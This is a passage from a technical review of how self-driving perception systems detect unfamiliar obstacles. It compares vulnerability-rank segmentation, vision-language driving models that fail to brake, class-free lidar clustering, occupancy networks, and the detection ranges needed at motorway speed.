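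The training data came entirely from CARLA, a driving simulator. Real datasets usually label all tarmac as "road", without separating the car's own lane from the oncoming one. The simulator provides the lane layout, the traffic light states and the class of every object, so the researchers could generate the ranks automatically. They used 3,752 frames from four simulated towns.

On familiar objects, including those in real pictures from Cityscapes, VOLA did about as well as the best of four vision-only networks trained on the same frames and ranks. Their results differed more on unfamiliar objects. The table shows the share of pixels given the correct vulnerability rank in real photographs of animals, lost cargo and other anomalies from the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The best vision-only network differs from row to row.

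| True rank | VOLA | Best vision-only network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (people and animals) | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| 3 (vehicles) | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 1 (light obstacles) | 38.3% | 25.8% |
| Mean of the three | 69.4% | 57.1% |

In a second test, with new objects in simulated streets, the means were 67.2% and 58.7%.

The researchers also gave six existing language-guided systems a written description of each rank, but did not train them on the ranks. The best of them, LISA, reached a mean of 53.9% on the real anomalies. It marked 69% of the anomalous pixels as not drivable, compared with 98.6% for VOLA and only 1% for CorrCLIP, another of the six. These results are further evidence against relying on catch-all prompts, since the descriptions specified almost exactly what a planner needs to know.

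The 98.6% is not a large improvement over the vision-only networks, which all scored at least 97.8%. The benchmark labels only the anomalies, so a system that marked the whole picture as not drivable would score 100%. VOLA's good results on ordinary Cityscapes roads show that it does not do this, but they don't measure how often it marks obstacles in the lane that aren't there.

### Why a ranked scale may cover new objects better

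The seven ranks and five ranks are also fixed lists, but every object has a correct place on them. A cow has a vulnerability rank even if nobody considered cows when defining the ranks, while a list of cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists has no correct label for it. The network can still choose the wrong rank.

The order of the ranks does not explain VOLA's results. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried two training penalties that take the order into account, and both gave less accurate maps than a penalty that treats the ranks as separate classes. The order could still be a second advantage, since confusing ranks 3 and 4 should do less harm than confusing 0 and 4.

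The scale is not enough by itself either. Mask2Former, one of the vision-only networks, learned the same ranks from the same frames as VOLA, but it ranked only 20.4% of the pixels on real people and animals correctly, compared with 77.5% for VOLA. Most of VOLA's advantage must therefore come from what Qwen3.5 had already learned. The comparison does not isolate the effect of language, because Qwen3.5 also learned from far more pictures than the other networks.

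A short scale also loses distinctions, since an empty plastic bag and a mattress could both count as light obstacles. VOLA did worst on this rank, misclassifying about 62% of its pixels, and the recall figures do not show whether the ranks it gave were too high or too low. An error of this kind can cause a crash, because Waymo's "damage score", which was too low for a utility pole in 2024, appears to be a similar estimate. The researchers have not yet connected VOLA to a planner, so its estimates do not yet affect driving.

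### Driving models without a class list

Two newer kinds of end-to-end system plan a path directly from camera images. Vision-language-action models start from a vision-language model, and world-action models start from a network that generates video. Neither needs to match an object to a class on a fixed list before reacting to it, so in principle they can handle an unfamiliar object, such as a cow, as easily as a car.

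*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six of these models react to an object in their way. The researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, on the path that the recording vehicle had driven. The object appeared in every camera view and earlier frame that the model used, and nothing else in the picture changed except for the object's shadow. Any difference between a model's plans with and without the object must therefore come from the object.

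The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and would have hit the object in 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car two seconds away can stop by braking at about 3.3 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of safe plans when the model could see the object two seconds ahead, in 3,228 scenes from the NAVSIM dataset.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
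|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Four of the six models barely reacted. NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did better, especially in scenes from NVIDIA's own data, which match their training. Even in their best case on those scenes, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

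Vocabulary does not explain these failures, because pedestrians and cars are on every class list. An ordinary detector trained on COCO's 80 classes found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera pictures. The test used familiar objects, so it gives no direct evidence about cows or mattresses. It does show that removing the class list is not enough to make a car brake for obstacles.

The inserted objects were not perfectly realistic, which could have confused the models. To check this, the researchers took real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed given to the models. The three models that use a single frame produced no safe plans when the collision was a second or less away, and produced safe plans in 23% to 29% of cases when it was two seconds away.

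The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan, which shows where they fail. When a pedestrian appeared, the reasoning usually changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping, but in most cases the planned path did not slow enough. Even when the researchers gave an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models still collided in most cases. Stationary cars caused a different problem, because the reasoning described the car as stationary in only a third of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and a quarter for Alpamayo 2.

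Greer and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising a scene and planning for it. When they added whole-picture features from CLIP and another image network to a planner, its average error over three seconds rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. They suggest that such features describe what a scene contains but not where things are.

### Training a model to brake

Standard driving data contains few emergencies, and more training on it can make a model's reactions to them worse. Over three training stages, ReCogDrive's score on the usual NAVSIM test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. In scenes where it was driving below 20 km/h, its improvement for a stationary car fell over the same stages from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3.

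Theodoridis and colleagues then trained ReCogDrive to brake. They inserted objects into 1,957 training scenes and calculated a path that stopped the car one metre before the object, or braked as hard as possible if it was too late to stop there. These examples made up a third of the training. Another third had the same objects beside the path, where the car should carry on, and the rest were unedited scenes. They retrained only the part of the model that produces the path, for 276 steps.

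| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars, rise in safe plans | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Inserted animals, rise in safe plans | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Real stationary vehicles, share of safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The retrained model rarely slowed without a reason. In the original scenes, its planned distance was at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases.

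The result for animals is the most relevant to unfamiliar objects, because the braking examples contained no animals. The retraining did not change the part of ReCogDrive that interprets pictures, so that part must already have represented something like "the path is blocked", and the retraining connected that to the brakes. But the underlying vision-language model had almost certainly seen many animals in its original training, so they were new only to the part that learned to brake.

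The test also scores a single plan, whereas a real car replans several times a second and might brake later. The training included objects that the car could safely pass but none that it could safely drive over, so the model had no examples from which to learn that it doesn't need to stop for an empty plastic bag.

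## Detecting obstacles without naming them

To stop for a cow, a car only needs to detect that something is in its lane. A sensor that measures distance can do this without a list of classes. If laser pulses bounce back from points a metre above the tarmac, something is there, and the planner can avoid it whatever it is.

### Grouping lidar points into objects

The automatic search that Li and colleagues used to collect CODA works in this way. The method, called COPG, combines a lidar point cloud with a camera picture:

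1. It removes the ground. An algorithm called RANSAC repeatedly fits a flat plane through a few random points and keeps the plane that has the most other points close to it. COPG deletes those points.
2. It groups the remaining points into objects, using an angle between neighbouring laser beams.
3. It projects each group onto the picture and draws a box around it, unless the group is very small or far away.
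4. It deletes boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and vegetation.
5. It deletes boxes that overlap an object an ordinary detector has found.

The angle rule in the second step decides whether two neighbouring points lie on the same surface. Suppose the beams are an angle α apart and hit something at distances d₁ (the longer) and d₂. The angle θ between the longer beam and the line joining the two points is given by

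tan θ = d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α)

COPG assigns two points to the same object if θ is above 8°. With beams 0.2° apart, points on a cow's flank at 20.0 and 20.2 metres give a θ of 19°, so COPG groups them. If the second point is instead on a hedge at 30 metres, θ is 0.4°, and COPG separates the cow from the hedge without having to identify either.

Li and colleagues compared COPG with Faster R-CNN on the German part of CODA, which was selected without COPG. The table shows the share of unusual objects each method found.

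| Object size | Required IoU | Faster R-CNN | COPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.5 | 8.3% | 44.9% |
| Large | 0.3 | 28.8% | 63.9% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 6.7% | 23.8% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 26.4% | 39.6% |

For large objects, COPG's recall was more than five times as high at an IoU of 0.5 and about twice as high at 0.3, so part of its advantage is that its boxes fit better. Even at the looser threshold of 0.3, COPG missed more than a third of the large objects.

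It did much worse on the Chinese part of CODA, where it produced 1,522 boxes for 4,413 labelled objects, so it could have found at most about a third of them. Its average recall was 5.1%, within Faster R-CNN's range of 4% to 8%. CODA's rows of cones and barriers might merge into single groups, and projecting lidar points onto an image often gives an inaccurate box.

Li and colleagues used COPG only to search recordings, not to drive a car. It left annotators about a tenth of the scenes to check. Its last two steps use trained networks with fixed class lists to filter out first background and then common road users. A car would not need the second filter, because it has to avoid ordinary cars too. It would need some replacement for the background filter, such as a map or its own planned path, to avoid braking for hedges.

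### Comparing the scene with an empty one

A fixed camera can detect unnamed objects with less computation by using background subtraction. The computer keeps a running average of the picture, subtracts it from each new frame and treats whatever remains as an object. Lopes, Lira and colleagues (2026), in *Data collection from highways*, used this method to count vehicles and recommend it for detecting livestock and dropped cargo, which may have no trained detector. Their system counted every vehicle in two short clips but only 2,014 of 2,352 in a 35-minute recording, mainly because vehicles close together merged into one shape. Shadows and camera shake also caused errors.

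Background subtraction does not work on a moving car, where the whole picture changes from frame to frame. Even with a fixed camera, it can lose an obstacle that lies still. If each new frame contributes 1% to the average, a mattress has faded 95% of the way into the background after 300 frames, or ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes a lidar version for railway crossings. The system keeps the points above the road surface and flags any that differ from a stored model of the scene. A car with a detailed 3D map could make a similar comparison, but parked cars and roadworks would also differ from the map.

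### Occupancy networks

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether something fills each one. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) set up this task for cameras. The network receives recent pictures from all the cameras around the car. On nuScenes, its grid has 640,000 voxels, each 0.4 metres on a side, and reaches 40 metres in each direction. Each voxel gets a state, such as free or occupied, and each occupied voxel also gets a class. Objects outside the class list are labelled "general object".

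People cannot label voxels from pictures alone, because a picture contains no accurate distances. Tian and colleagues instead built the training labels from lidar, by combining the points from many sweeps and tracing the path of each laser pulse. A voxel that reflected a pulse counts as occupied, one that a pulse passed through counts as free, and one that no pulse reached counts as unobserved. A car that drives with cameras alone may therefore still depend on lidar during development.

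In *UnO*, Agro, Sykora and colleagues (2024) at the self-driving company Waabi trained a lidar network without class labels. Their method treats the space between the sensor and each lidar point as free, and the 10 centimetres behind the point as occupied. A pulse that returns from 30 metres away therefore supplies 300 times as much free space as occupied space. To keep free space from dominating the training, the researchers used 900,000 positions of each kind. When they later adapted the network to find vehicles using 100 labelled frames, it reached a mean average precision of 52.3%, compared with 43.6% for a version trained without the balancing.

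UnO also forecasts which space will be occupied up to three seconds ahead. For a pedestrian on the pavement, it can mark both the pavement and the crossing as possibly occupied. This partly makes up for the missing label, because the planner gets an estimate of an object's movement without needing its class.

Agro and colleagues tested their method against labelled boxes that it had not used in training. At the same precision, it found more of the occupied space than an earlier unsupervised method for almost every class, including strollers. But strollers could have appeared in the unlabelled training recordings, so the test does not show how well the method detects kinds of objects absent from them.

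### Whether the training labels bring the class list back

A wrong class in an occupancy grid is less serious than a wrong class from a detector, because a voxel mislabeled "motorcycle" is still marked as occupied. But the class list can affect which voxels a planner treats as blocked.

Labelling voxels by vote can hide small obstacles. According to *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024), researchers commonly give each voxel the class that most of its lidar points have. If a voxel at road level contains nine points on tarmac and four on a strip of tyre, its label is "road". A network trained on such labels may mark similar debris as drivable surface.

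Tian and colleagues use labelled boxes to keep a moving object's points together when they combine sweeps, but they acknowledge that running animals may have no box and so appear blurred. Over ten seconds of combined sweeps, an unboxed cow walking at one metre per second would leave a ten-metre trail of occupied voxels in the training labels.

Their results for general objects were poor. On the Waymo data, their own camera network had an IoU of 6.3% for general objects, compared with 28.1% for vehicles and 68.0% for road. IoU penalizes position errors more heavily for small objects. If an object two voxels long is placed one voxel off, its IoU is 0.33, while the same error for an object ten voxels long gives 0.82. The measure also counts a bin labeled as a pedestrian as an error, although the car would still avoid it. The 6.3% therefore overstates the danger by an unknown amount.

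Newer experiments used objects deliberately left out of training. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add 26 kinds of unusual object to real street pictures, then estimated each object's position in three dimensions. They also used 578 real frames from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, a collection by Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), who had placed most of the objects on the road themselves.

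One existing camera network, CGFormer, often labelled animals and garbage bags as bicycles or motorcycles with high confidence. The researchers' own network labelled a real box on the road as a motorcycle. In both cases the planner would at least receive an obstacle. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example, in which a network called SGN kept only a few scattered voxels of some clothing.

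Both papers add a score for how unusual each voxel looks. They give the lowest score to any voxel the network marked as empty, so the score cannot recover an object whose voxels were all marked empty, just as filtering a detector's boxes cannot recover an object that never got a box. The table shows results from *ProOOD* on a measure similar to average precision, where 100% is perfect and small position errors do not lower the result.

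| Method | Painted objects, within 0.8 m | Painted objects, within 1.2 m | Real objects, within 0.8 m | Real objects, within 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGN with the 2025 score | 8.2% | 22.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| The 2025 method | 10.8% | 23.4% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| *ProOOD* with SGN | 27.9% | 62.7% | 8.0% | 24.2% |

The 2026 method performs much better on painted objects, but its results on real ones are still low, even with a tolerance of about a third of a lane's width. These figures measure whether the network recognised an object as unusual. Neither paper's main results include how much of the space filled by unseen objects the network marked as occupied, which is the figure that matters most for planning.

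Lidar networks that classify every point have the same weakness. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that one baseline found only 17.7% of the unusual objects in Nekrasov and colleagues' validation data, despite an AUROC of 91%. The sensor had measured points on these objects, but the network treated most of the objects as familiar.

### What companies run beside the detector

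Autoware uses unclassified groups of lidar points and a free-space grid to detect obstacles without naming them, and Waymo separately checks every planned path. Cruise's taxi in San Francisco braked because it detected "occupied space", which is evidence that this kind of system can respond when classification fails, though it braked too late. None of these accounts includes a measurement of how many obstacles such a system would catch without the object detector.

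Companies disagree about which sensors the channel needs. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Cameras are cheap and easy to install, and they record much finer detail than lidar or radar. According to *GHySSeg* (Palos and García, 2026), the main drawbacks of spinning lidars are that they are expensive, stick up above the roof and have fast-moving parts. These drawbacks are becoming less important because carmakers including Xiaomi, BYD, NIO and Mercedes-Benz now fit cheaper lidars with few or no moving parts.

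The best argument for lidar is that it measures distance directly, even in complete darkness, while a single camera has to infer it. This matters most for unfamiliar objects, because the assumptions or training behind the inference may not fit them, as Volvo found with hopping kangaroos. Camera-based occupancy networks scored low on real obstacles, which is consistent with this argument but does not settle the dispute, since lidar networks that depend on classes also did badly on such objects. A fair test would compare a camera network with class-free lidar clustering on the same obstacles at the same distances.

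Radar can help at long range, but a detector that uses it may still depend on a fixed list of classes. *CLOCs-R* (2026) uses radar to support detections of distant objects that the camera detector misses. The radar changes the scores of boxes that a trained lidar detector has already proposed, so it cannot add an obstacle that the lidar detector left out.

### Where geometry misleads

A filter that removes the ground can also remove a flat strip of tyre tread. Suppose the tread is 5 centimetres high. A lane 3.5 metres wide that slopes 2% sideways for drainage drops 7 centimetres from one edge to the other, and an error of 0.1° in the plane fitted to the ground produces a height error of 17 centimetres at 100 metres. The filter has to tolerate such differences or it will report the road itself as an obstacle, but a tolerance that wide also removes the tread. Nekrasov and colleagues note that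 ground removal misses many smaller objects.

The usual accuracy figures do not show this problem. Palos and García cite a ground filter with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 96%. If a sweep has 100,000 points and 20 of them are on the tread, losing all 20 barely changes the score. Palos and García's own method looks for sudden steps in height along each scan line, so gentle slopes affect it less. It can detect kerbs about 10 centimetres high, but a tread half that height would be harder to detect.

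Steam can cause the opposite error. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that rain, fog and snow scatter laser pulses and produce false lidar points. Steam from a drain could plausibly do the same, and a car that brakes for anything above the road would then stop for it. Ignoring all clouds of steam or smoke is also unsafe, since thick smoke can hide a fire engine. Zoox recalled its software after a taxi drove into heavy smoke. Slowing down is a reasonable response because the car cannot measure what is behind the cloud.

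Braking for a plastic bag is a mistake, even though lidar correctly measures the space the bag fills. It gives the bag's size and position but not its weight. Several sweeps might show the bag drifting or changing shape, which would be a reason to brake gently, but a bag caught on something heavy could move in the same way.

Tall grass hanging over a narrow road also rises above the ground and forms a group of points. A driver would brush past it, but a purely geometric system might stop. COPG's background filter would remove the grass because it is vegetation, but it might remove a fallen tree for the same reason. To tell grass from a fallen tree, the system needs some information about what the object is, or at least how stiff it is.

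A distant dark object may reflect too little light to produce any lidar points. Agro and colleagues leave places without lidar points unlabelled in training rather than labelling them free. A planner should also distinguish unmeasured places from free ones, but treating every unmeasured place as blocked would stop the car constantly, since distant road surfaces can also fail to return a pulse. In daylight, a camera may detect the object better if it stands out against the road.

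### Range and resolution at motorway speed

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 metres every second. The table uses the earlier braking formula, with the same reaction time and physical limit, for a stationary obstacle.

| Distance at first detection | Braking needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m (edge of the *Occ3D* grid for nuScenes) | 22.4 m/s² | Hits it at about 97 km/h |
| 50 m (COPG's distance limit) | 16.6 m/s² | Hits it at about 82 km/h |
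| 76 m | 10.0 m/s² | Just stops |
| 120 m | 6.0 m/s² | Stops with hard braking |
| 228 m | 3.0 m/s² | Stops gently |

A system that finds every obstacle within 50 metres would therefore be useful in a city but could not prevent this crash. Nekrasov and colleagues also limit their tests to 50 metres, although they labelled objects up to 150 metres away, so good results on their benchmark would be weak evidence of how well a system works on motorways.

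At longer distances, lidar may not return enough points to detect an obstacle. In an example from *CLOCs-R*, one car gets about 2,000 points at 14 metres and another gets 39 at 63 metres. If the number falls with the square of the distance, a car at 120 metres would get about 11. A mattress lying flat, 2 metres wide and 20 centimetres thick, shows roughly a seventh of the area of a car's rear, so it would get one or two points at that distance. Nekrasov and colleagues leave out objects with fewer than five points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), which tested roadside lidars, found that sparse points affect small and slender objects most.

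The mattress could also lie entirely between two lidar beams. If the beams are 0.2° apart vertically, the gap between them is 42 centimetres at 120 metres. A camera with 30 pixels per degree would record the mattress as a patch about 29 pixels wide and 3 high. The camera provides more detail than the lidar, but the camera system still has to determine that the patch is a solid object and how far away it is.

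Newer lidars reach much further. In *AevaScenes* (2026), labelled objects between 200 and 400 metres away average 13 to 15 lidar points each. This average covers only objects that annotators could find, so low debris probably gets fewer points. The sensor also measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the car. This helps to pick out a distant moving vehicle, but not a mattress, because the mattress is as still as the road around it.

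A system can collect more points by combining sweeps, but this takes time. At ten sweeps a second, five sweeps would collect about eight points from the mattress instead of one or two. The car would travel another 14 metres between the first sweep and the fifth, and the braking needed would rise from 6.0 to 6.9 m/s². The car could instead drive more slowly. If it can reliably find small obstacles only within 50 metres, and its developer wants to limit braking to 6 m/s², its top speed should be about 80 km/h.
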